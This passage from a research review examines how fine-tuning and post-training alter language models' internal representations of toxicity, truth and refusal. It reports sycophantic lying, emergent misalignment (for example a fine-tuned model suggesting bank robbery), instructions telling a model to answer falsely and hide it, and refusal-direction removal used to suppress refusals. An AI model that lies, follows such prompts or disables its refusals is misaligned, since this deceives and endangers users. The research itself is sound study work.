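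The two versions trained on different highlights as well as different labels, so the labels alone may not explain the difference in attention. The highlights are the more likely cause, because flipped labels barely changed the order of attention in GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2. Random seeds could also contribute, since two hard models with different seeds might not overlap perfectly.

Attention is also an uncertain guide to the concept a model uses. A high attention weight shows that information can flow from a word, but not how the network uses it, and Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect the model's reasoning. When they deleted the most attended words from HateXplain posts, the hard model's confidence in its answer fell by 0.42 and the soft model's by 0.33. The soft model's most attended words therefore explained less of its decision, and it may also have relied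 on words with low attention weights.

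## Harm, toxicity and truth inside released models

Training changes a model's hidden states even when annotators agree on the labels, so showing that disagreement altered a concept requires a baseline. Released models can provide one. Many developers publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version post-trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Comparing these pairs shows how much post-training usually changes concepts such as toxicity and truth. The comparison can't isolate the effect of disagreement, because post-training combines many datasets and usually several methods.

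### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

A long-standing view is that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's access to concepts it already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this on small transformers whose abilities they knew precisely. They built some of the models by compiling a program into network weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. The researchers could arrange the fine-tuning data so that the second count always exceeded the first by a fixed number q, which meant a model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding q.

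Fine-tuned models typically learned a small addition, which Jain and colleagues called a wrapper. A linear probe could still recover the original model's output, and removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original task, was often enough to bring the old behaviour back. Experiments on models trained on simple children's stories also supported this conclusion.

Adding q to an old count doesn't change how the strings are ranked, so it resembles a threshold shift. If hate speech classifiers worked this way, training on majority votes would preserve their earlier distinctions. But the artificial tasks were close to what the models could already do, and every string had a correct answer. Larger models are a harder test of the view.

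### Toxicity in prompts and continuations

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) compared how toxic models' outputs were with how well linear probes could predict toxicity from the models' hidden states. They studied more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models, sampling 25 continuations for each of 22,000 prompts. Perspective API, an automated moderation tool, scored each text for general toxicity and for five narrower types: profanity, insults, sexual content, identity attacks and threats. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states over the prompt and, separately, over the continuation. They trained probes to predict the scores from these averages and used the correlation between predicted and actual scores to measure how strongly the model encoded toxicity.

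| Hidden states from | Score to predict | Highest correlation, average of six base models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Toxicity of the continuation | 0.72 |
| Prompt | Toxicity of the worst continuation | 0.67 |

The correlations peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. They were higher for types of toxicity that depend on single words. To measure this dependence, Waldis and colleagues subtracted each prompt's score from the score of its most toxic word alone. By this measure, sexual content and profanity depend mostly on individual words, while threats and identity attacks depend more on context. The models encoded threats less strongly than general toxicity, and information about identity attacks peaked later, at layer 7. An early-layer probe for general toxicity may therefore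 mainly detect vocabulary, which would make it a poor test for contested posts, such as those that quote a slur.

Instruction tuning nearly halved the toxicity of the worst continuations of toxic prompts, from 0.62 to 0.33. The tuned models' hidden states carried more information than the base models' about the toxicity of the prompt, especially in the upper layers and for threats and insults, but less about the toxicity of the continuation. The continuation result is hard to interpret because the tuned models produced fewer very toxic continuations, and correlations tend to fall when scores vary less. The prompt result doesn't have this problem, since both kinds of model received the same prompts.

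Comparisons between models also suggest that a model can become less toxic without losing the concept of toxicity. Models that retained more information about a toxic prompt while generating the continuation produced less toxic text, with a correlation of −0.89. To test whether the information was the cause, Waldis and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in a base OLMo model, from layer 2 to layer 10. Toxicity rose by an average of 2.0 points out of 100, and by 6.2 when they skipped layer 7. They conclude that information about toxicity in the prompt helps a model avoid producing toxic text. But skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, so general damage to the model could explain some of the increase.

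Detoxification with DPO, by contrast, removed a lot of information about toxicity from the upper layers, but also information about unrelated properties, such as the length of the input. A study that probed only for toxicity could mistake this general loss for a change in one concept. A study comparing majority and soft labels should therefore also probe for a property unrelated to the labels. The loss of toxicity information may not be complete, either. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), probes refitted after similar training regained high accuracy on a one-billion-parameter model.

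### A stable direction for plain facts

Truth seems to move less than toxicity, at least for simple statements. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, supervised (fine-tuned only on example answers) and fully post-trained models from the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They used five sets of statements to compute each model's truth direction, the difference between its average hidden states for true and false statements, and tested it on a sixth set.

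A frozen probe from the base model did about as well on the post-trained Llama's hidden states as the post-trained model's own probe. For statements about cities, the frozen probe was 95.9% accurate and the model's own probe was 94.7% accurate. Across the six test sets, the frozen probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below that of the model's own probe to 3.8 points above it.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's answer by using them for steering. They added the truth direction to the hidden states to turn an answer of "false" into "true", and subtracted it to do the reverse. They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change in P(true) − P(false). On the cities test set, steering the post-trained Llama with the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for its own direction. The effects of the two directions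 never differed by more than 0.04 on any test set.

Another test swapped individual hidden states between the base model and the post-trained one. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently added new representations of facts while leaving the old ones usable, which is a slightly larger change than adding a wrapper.

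All these statements were simple and unambiguous, such as statements about which country a city is in. A direction can still separate plainly true statements from plainly false ones even if its ranking of borderline statements changes. The result is therefore a baseline for uncontested facts and doesn't show how stable a model's judgement is on claims that divide annotators.

### Where truth representations do change

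Post-training had a larger effect when the test included other forms of untruth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. For example, a user might claim to have a PhD in mathematics and suggest a wrong answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance) in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

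The 70-billion-parameter chat model still contained the information, since a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranged the truth directions and moved sycophancy away from the others. The comparison may exaggerate this shift, because the sycophancy examples were answers that the tested model had changed. If the base and chat models changed their answers on different questions, part of the drop could come from the difference in questions.

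Ying and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of comparing directions. The 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but the data varied along fewer than 100 of them. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally, including those in which the probes' weights are mostly noise. They used a version that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

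$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between two models' directions is therefore weak evidence of a changed concept unless a frozen probe also fails.

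The change is clearer with negation. Laubrock tested six base models on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Refitted probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six, but some of the models answered badly. On the scale where 0 is chance and 4.54 is the maximum, OLMo 2's answers scored 0.80 and Apertus's scored −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54, respectively. So far this looks like improved access to information the models already had.

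Other tests showed that the representation had changed too. In both base models, a probe trained on plain statements ranked negated ones in the wrong order, apparently because it scored them as if the "not" were absent. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly, though only weakly in OLMo 2. Laubrock also copied the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the words of the statement into the base model. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, this alone produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus it never produced more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement, where the model computes its answer. Fine-tuning can thus produce similar gains in different ways, mainly by changing how the model represents the statement in OLMo 2 and mainly by changing how it uses that representation in Apertus.

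### Refusal and confidence

The refusal direction changed more than the truth direction did. Du and colleagues computed it in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from a model's hidden states to suppress refusals, or added it to cause them. The table shows how often the post-trained Llama refused when they used directions from different versions of the model.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
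|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Post-trained model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the post-trained Llama, so post-training had replaced the direction or changed it substantially. The base direction did affect the supervised model, where adding it caused refusals of 85% of harmless requests. Other developers tuned the supervised model from the same base with their own data, so it isn't an earlier stage of the post-trained Llama. Its direction still worked fairly well on the post-trained Llama, which suggests that different post-training data can produce similar refusal mechanisms.

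Refusing a request is different from judging it harmful, so a change in a model's refusal direction doesn't imply a change in its concept of harm. Fine-tuning on disputed refusals might mainly change this direction and leave the model's recognition of harm as it was.

The source of changes in confidence is less clear. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which scale all of a model's output scores up or down with little effect on their order. They used weights to identify ten of these neurons in each model's last layer and found mostly the same neurons, with similar properties, before and after post-training. They conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. However, the same neurons could respond more strongly after post-training, and comparing weights would not reveal that.

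Post-training changes a model's confidence considerably. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts they would judge came from an AI. An ideal judge's log-odds that a text came from an AI would shift by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two. The base models' log-odds shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The post-trained models' log-odds also varied more between texts. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers more extreme in general, so hard labels are not necessarily the cause when a model gives more extreme answers on contested items.

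### The weights that generate harm

Most of these studies read or edit hidden states. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed weights instead. They first collected harmful answers from a model whose refusals they had disabled. For each weight W, they computed

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where L is the loss on the harmful answers, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce them. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I, so weights with strongly negative scores help to generate the answers. From these, the researchers excluded any weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

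Pruning about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to reduce harmful output. Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models with attacks that disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score fell by 97%, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most 10 percentage points. Under these attacks, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

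After pruning, the Llama model also refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The removed weights are necessary for generating harmful content but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights would not work at all.

Orgad and colleagues also report that harmful generation is more compressed in aligned models, meaning that pruning can remove more of it for the same loss of general ability. They compared OLMo 3 at successive stages of training, again allowing pruning to lower trivia scores by at most 10 points.

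| OLMo 3 after | Reduction in harm, refusal intact | Reduction in harm, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, much of the reduction in harmful output that pruning caused came from more frequent refusals, since most of it disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. After DPO, the reduction persisted with refusal disabled, so pruning had damaged the model's ability to generate harmful content. This is evidence of internal reorganisation, since a wrapper that only adds refusals can't easily explain the result.

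The evidence that alignment caused the change is weaker. Each stage added more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the causes. The pattern is also much weaker in Qwen2.5-14B, where pruning reduced harm by 93.5% in the base model and 96.3% in the aligned one, while lowering trivia scores by at most 5 points. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the base model's training data already included examples of refusal.

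### Generating harm and recognising it

Toxicity annotators judge text that someone else wrote, so their labels concern recognizing harm. To test recognition separately from generation, Orgad and colleagues also asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. The models at first refused many of these questions too. When the researchers supplied a neutral or suitable opening to get past the refusals, the models kept most of their ability to detect and explain harm. The sets of weights behind generation, refusal, explanation and detection barely overlapped, with a Jaccard similarity below 0.033 for every pair. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored most of the ability to generate harmful content, so pruning had left much of the underlying knowledge intact.

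Pruning impaired Qwen2.5-14B's detection of harmful requests while leaving its other abilities mostly intact, but in the Llama model it also reduced trivia accuracy and made the text less coherent. Fine-tuning on contested toxicity labels could therefore have wider side effects in some models than in others. The pruning results can't predict those effects, because the experiments used blatantly harmful requests, such as how to poison someone, and no disputed labels.

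In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The abstract of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributed this to the compression of the harm-generating weights. In the later version, pruning those weights didn't prevent emergent misalignment, but pruning a different small set did. The compression of the harm-generating weights is therefore no reason to expect that training on a few disputed harm labels will change a model's behaviour broadly.

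### Whose judgement a probe learns

A probe depends on its training labels, which usually don't show where annotators disagreed. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), researchers trained a toxicity probe on 561,808 online comments, each labeled either toxic or non-toxic. They used the probe to find vectors in the model that promote toxic words. Two of the main components of these vectors promoted words about sex and the body, which the researchers attribute to the dataset and the model. Annotators with a different concept of toxicity might not object to such words, so a probe trained on their labels could learn a different direction.

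A probe trained on majority labels can miss a concept that only a minority of annotators flag. Suppose half of all posts contain a slur and half, independently, express contempt for a group, and a model represents the two properties along separate directions. Two annotators flag slurs and the third flags contempt, so the majority label depends only on slurs. Subtracting the average hidden state of the posts labelled harmless from that of the posts labelled toxic gives the slur direction, because contempt is equally common in both sets of posts. If fine-tuning erased contempt from the hidden states, a frozen majority probe would still be 100% accurate, while the accuracy of a probe trained on the third annotator's labels would fall to 50%.

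Training on the annotators' average only partly solves the problem. A linear probe fitted to the share of toxic votes would give slurs a weight of 2/3 and contempt a weight of 1/3. It would detect that the model had lost the concept of contempt, but its single direction mixes two concepts, so it can't show whose judgement the model had lost. Separate probes for each annotator could show this if each person had labelled enough posts.

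The studies of released models have the same limitation. Waldis and colleagues used scores from Perspective API, and they acknowledge that annotators' attitudes to toxicity vary widely. For truth, Du and colleagues used unambiguous statements, while Ying and colleagues filtered out ambiguous examples and based their ethical category on behaviour "generally recognized as ethical". A direction may therefore stay stable in these tests because the consensus is stable, even if the distinctions that matter to dissenting annotators have changed.

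## Training a model on answers it represents as false

A training label can contradict what a model has already learned, even when all the annotators agree. Suppose developers fine-tune a language model on examples that all place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. Before fine-tuning, the model gives Paris a much higher probability than Madrid, and a linear probe for truth would score the Madrid answer as false.

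Labels on contested claims can also contradict a model. Suppose a model gives a claim a 90% chance of being true. If all three annotators label it false, the gradient on the score for "true" is 0.9. If one of them labels it true, the soft label reduces the gradient to 0.57, but majority vote leaves it at 0.9. But only some of the majority labels in a dataset will contradict the model. Most experiments on answers that contradict a model use training sets in which every answer is false, so the model has a consistent pattern to learn.

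### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write code with security holes, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The broadly harmful behaviour that can follow such narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

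Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features, each with its own direction. Comparing the features before and after fine-tuning, they found that one that had become more active responds mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's hidden states made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' hidden states suppressed such answers. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, who also behave badly in other areas.

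Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared only after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it.

### Five levels of wrongness

The answers in these experiments were often harmful as well as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether false but harmless answers can also misalign a model, and whether the effect depends on how strongly the model disbelieves them. They measured belief by the probability the model assigns to an answer and the answer's score on a truth probe.

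The researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer was Madrid, a level 3 answer was London, and a level 5 answer had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

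Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately, and on correct answers as a control. After training on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. General knowledge stayed largely intact.

In all four areas, models became more misaligned when the base model had given the trained answers less probability relative to the correct ones. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on test questions from Betley and colleagues, and stronger than 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). With only five levels per area, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the weaker ones could each be due to chance. But the pattern appeared in every area, and it appeared again with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

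After fine-tuning, three measures of the models' beliefs gave conflicting results:

- In their own words, the models gave answers about as wrong as the ones they had trained on, even to new questions.
- In multiple-choice questions, which offered the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, they still preferred the true answer.
- The truth probe had more difficulty separating the trained kind of answer from the truth as wrongness increased. Before fine-tuning, it had separated the most wrong answers most easily.

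Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment. But the multiple-choice result may have a simpler explanation. The models were trained on full written answers, so they may have learned to write wrong answers but not to choose wrong letters. If so, their preference for the true letter would show that they can still find the right answer, but not that they represent their written answers as false while producing them.

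The researchers also asked the models 50 neutral questions unrelated to the training data and projected the hidden states onto eight persona vectors. Projections onto the dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors increased most, and they increased more at higher levels of wrongness.

### One false fact at a time

Developers rarely train models on thousands of deliberately wrong answers, but they do update individual facts. To imitate such updates, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught Qwen3.6-27B one false fact at a time, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. They started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 for which the base model already represented the true version as true. Most of the training questions didn't ask for the fact directly. For example, one asked for help planning a weekend trip from London to Paris.

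The researchers generated the false answers in two ways. For the instructed version, a system prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, based on a particular false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They removed the prompts before fine-tuning, so the models trained only on the questions and answers.

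They measured how much of the original belief survived with

$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\text{mean}(s_{\text{true}})-\text{mean}(s_{\text{false}})}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{control}})}$$

where s is a statement's score on the truth probe, and the denominator is the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. If true statements about the referendum score 3 on average, false ones score 1 and the spread is 2, the surviving belief is 1. A negative value means that the false version now scores as more true than the real one.

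All the models trained on the instructed version stated the false fact, but they differed in how much of their original belief survived. The more of it survived, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The 0.96 apparently excludes the model trained on a false fact about Pluto, which was much more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. Excluding the worst-fitting model after seeing the results would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

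Immersive training usually caused less misalignment than instructed training. On the AISI questions, it caused less for 11 of the 12 facts and the same amount for the other, about mitochondria. On the Betley questions, it caused less for all 12, although the difference was tiny for three of them. If the framing made no difference, all 12 results would go in the same direction only about once in 2,000 tries. Most of the immersive models also had a negative surviving belief, which means that, by the probe's measure, they had come to represent the false fact as true.

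The probe measures only one aspect of belief. Anthropic, an AI company, also considers whether a model uses an implanted fact when reasoning about indirectly related questions, and whether it keeps to the fact when another model argues against it. A model that passes the probe test could still fail on either of these criteria.

### Screening the two datasets

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested, on seven of the facts, whether a developer could tell before training which version of a dataset would do more damage. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any of the false-fact datasets, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25% as harmful. Both can detect harmful content, since they flagged at least 75% of the answers in two datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice, so the low rates show that the false answers contained very little of it.

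A classifier that only counts words told the instructed and immersive answers apart with 89% accuracy. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, accuracy fell to 60%, not far above chance, because the classifier had mostly learned wording specific to each fact.

Persona vectors can also be used to screen data by measuring which traits the answers activate in the base model. Both versions of the false answers scored higher than true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the vectors detect falsehood but can't be used to predict which version will misalign a model more. However, the instructed version scored higher on sycophancy for each of the seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. They caution that the sycophancy vector may have detected the compliant tone that the instructions produced.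 With only two versions, any trait that consistently differs between them will appear to predict misalignment, so a fair test would need the same facts written in many more ways.

The vectors did better at ranking the five levels of wrongness. Within each area, the training data's dishonesty score generally rose with wrongness, with a typical rank correlation of 0.8. But when the researchers pooled all four areas, the score's correlation with misalignment was only 0.05, because some areas had higher baseline scores than others. A single dishonesty cut-off therefore could not have separated safe datasets from dangerous ones.

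### Does surviving belief cause misalignment?

The results of the two experiments in *Knowingly Wrong* agree less than the researchers suggest. In the single-fact experiment, the most misaligned models were those in which the truth probe still favoured the truth most strongly. In the experiment with five levels, misalignment was highest where the probe was worst at separating the trained answers from the truth. Internal inconsistency explains both results only because it refers to a conflict between the probe and what the model says in the first experiment, but also involves the multiple-choice answers in the second.

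Wrong answers also differ in how absurd they are. The model presumably represented both Madrid and London as false locations for the Eiffel Tower, and the Gulf of Mexico differs from them mainly in being absurd. Wang and colleagues found that obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Absurd training answers may therefore strengthen a different character than subtly wrong ones do, whether or not the model represents them as false.

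Their results on misalignment also went in the opposite direction, since subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. The conflict isn't direct, because their data consisted largely of advice that could hurt someone, and their grader excluded satirical or absurd answers, which the models trained on obvious errors gave more often. Still, if stronger disbelief generally produced more misalignment, the obviously wrong advice should have caused more of it.

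Another possible cause is the size of the update. Answers that the base model finds improbable produce larger gradients, so answers it disbelieves also cause larger early updates. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that many comparisons between datasets overlook training settings such as the learning rate, and it examines how misalignment relates to how much a model learns from its data. For *Knowingly Wrong*, one could train on each level of wrongness until the weights had changed by the same amount, then check whether the most wrong answers still did the most damage.

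The comparison of instructed and immersive answers is better evidence than either correlation because the false fact is the same in both, and it is the closest the study comes to changing belief experimentally. At the same level of surviving belief, however, the immersive models were less misaligned than the instructed ones, so the framing must also affect misalignment in some way other than through surviving belief. The instructed answers came from a model that had been told to answer incorrectly and hide it, and traces of that role may remain in the text even without the prompt.

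Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier experiments, whose training answers came from a model told to be wrong. Training on those answers might simply pass on the misbehaviour that the prompt had caused. They addressed this concern with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding incorrect answers still caused misalignment, so the effect doesn't require text written by a model told to be wrong. But such text could explain part of the difference between two datasets of written answers.

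Research on insecure code suggests that the apparent intention behind an answer also matters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that most of the misalignment disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the same code for educational purposes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way still write insecure code at similar rates. A model that can detect the security holes would detect them in both versions of the training data, so training it to write code it represents as insecure isn't enough to cause broad misalignment.

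The two explanations may still be compatible. A false statement is a lie if the speaker knows it is false, and a mistake otherwise. If the model still believes the true answers, the false training answers could be more typical of a dishonest character than a mistaken one, and training on them would then strengthen the dishonest character.

Low misalignment on standard questions can also be misleading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the system prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar effect in GPT-4.1 on some questions, but hardly any in GPT-4o. The immersive models in *Knowingly Wrong* might also behave worse on questions closer to their training topics.

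A stronger causal test would first train one copy of a model on the immersive story until it represented the false fact as true, and train another copy on a true story of the same length. Both copies would then train on the same instructed answers. If training on these answers causes misalignment because the model still represents them as false, the first copy should become less misaligned than the second.

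### What a probe detects after training on wrong answers

Training on incorrect answers clearly changes a model's hidden states, but it is hard to tell what the change means. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One version was trained on correct answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other on plausible but incorrect answers. Zolfaghari then trained linear probes to classify which version a hidden state came from.

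The probes were almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 in every model (0.5 is chance). In four of the five models, they reached 1.000 within the first three layers. On academic questions from MMLU, the AUC was at least 0.99 for those four models and 0.91 for the smallest. On the original models, the best probes reached only 0.72 to 0.84.

A control experiment makes the near-perfect scores much less informative. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to the difference between correct and incorrect answers. A probe could tell these copies apart just as well, with an AUC of at least 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Any two low-rank adapters apparently change the hidden states in distinguishable ways, whatever they were trained on.

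Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the signal for honesty, because the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. But the control copies are a different pair of adapters from the honest and dishonest versions, and each pair may have its own fingerprint. Two such fingerprints would normally be close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the low similarity doesn't rule out that the "honesty" direction is mostly a fingerprint too. Training several pairs of models on correct and incorrect answers would be more informative, because a direction related to honesty should recur across pairs.

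The direction also failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, and its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The rewording may not be the only cause, because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and the adapters in this test may have had different training settings. Adding the direction to the honest models' hidden states had no consistent effect on how often they answered incorrectly, and strong additions often turned the output into repetitive nonsense. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion and doesn't claim that the dishonest models still represented the correct answers.

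A probe that distinguishes a model trained on majority labels from one trained on soft labels may detect only that they have different adapters. The comparison also needs two models trained on the same kind of label with different random seeds, to measure how well a probe can tell adapters apart when the label type is the same.

A truth probe also can't distinguish truth from compliance if the model gives the prescribed answer in every example used to fit the probe, and that answer is always true or always false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can fail even when a linear classifier could still recover the truth. It recommends testing on cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, and checking whether the hidden states changed or only the probe did. If the probe in *Knowingly Wrong* was not refitted after fine-tuning, a rotated truth direction could explain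 its poor performance on the most wrong answers, and a refitted probe might still have separated them.

### How a truth direction can arise

Knowing why language models have a truth direction helps predict how false labels affect it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, the next claim is more likely to be false. A model can therefore predict what comes next more accurately if it tracks whether the text so far is true.

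They tested the idea in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of two subjects and their attributes, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a model has memorised the correct attributes, knowing whether the first pair is correct reduces its average loss on the second by up to

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

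bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network detects a false pair by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. In simplified form, it computes

$$\zeta(x,y)=\beta\,(u_{g(x)}-u_y)-\alpha\,(e_x-e_{g^{-1}(y)})$$

where x is the subject, y is the attribute in the text, g(x) is the memorised attribute, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The vectors e and u stand for subjects and attributes, and α and β are positive numbers. For "France, Paris", both brackets are zero. For "France, Rome", the differences between Paris and Rome and between France and Italy remain, which makes the hidden state longer. The network then scales every hidden state to the same length. Without the leftover terms, the prediction for the next attribute keeps more of that length, so the model is more confident after a true pair.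 Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, this scaling is also what makes true and false pairs linearly separable.

When 99% of the sequences were true, the model memorised the attributes within 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences also memorised first and learned a truth direction later. In Llama-3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, the correct last word of a true sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the hidden states along the truth direction made the correct word more likely again.

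Evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events mentioned in the same news article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. In annotations of this kind, however, the label normally marks an event that didn't happen according to the article. An article can correctly report that several events didn't happen without making a false statement.

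A similar mechanism in large models could explain why the framing mattered in *Knowingly Wrong*. Training on a coherent story may replace the memorised fact, so that the false claim matches what the model has memorised and scores as true. Training on instructed answers may instead leave the original fact in place and only change the model's answer. This is speculative, since nobody has examined the memorised facts in those models.

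In the toy model, calling an attribute "true" only means that it appears with its subject more often than any other attribute during training. When texts are evenly divided on a claim, the model may have no dominant memory to compare it with, so a truth probe may give the claim a middling or unstable score.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total probability of the correct solution and every possible error. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

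With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, and three smaller models scored below 50%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so none preferred the correct solution. Models can therefore filter out some random errors, but they usually treat a consistent error as a second, equally good answer. Summing over all possible errors was essential because, if an error can take ten forms, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%, and so appears to prefer the correct answer in every one-to-one comparison.

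This is one of the closest experiments to training on conflicting truth labels, but it measured only outputs. A "true" or "false" label also allows only one wrong answer, so random mistakes about a claim are all the same. Part of what helped the largest model may therefore be missing when annotators disagree about a claim.

### From uniformly false answers to split votes

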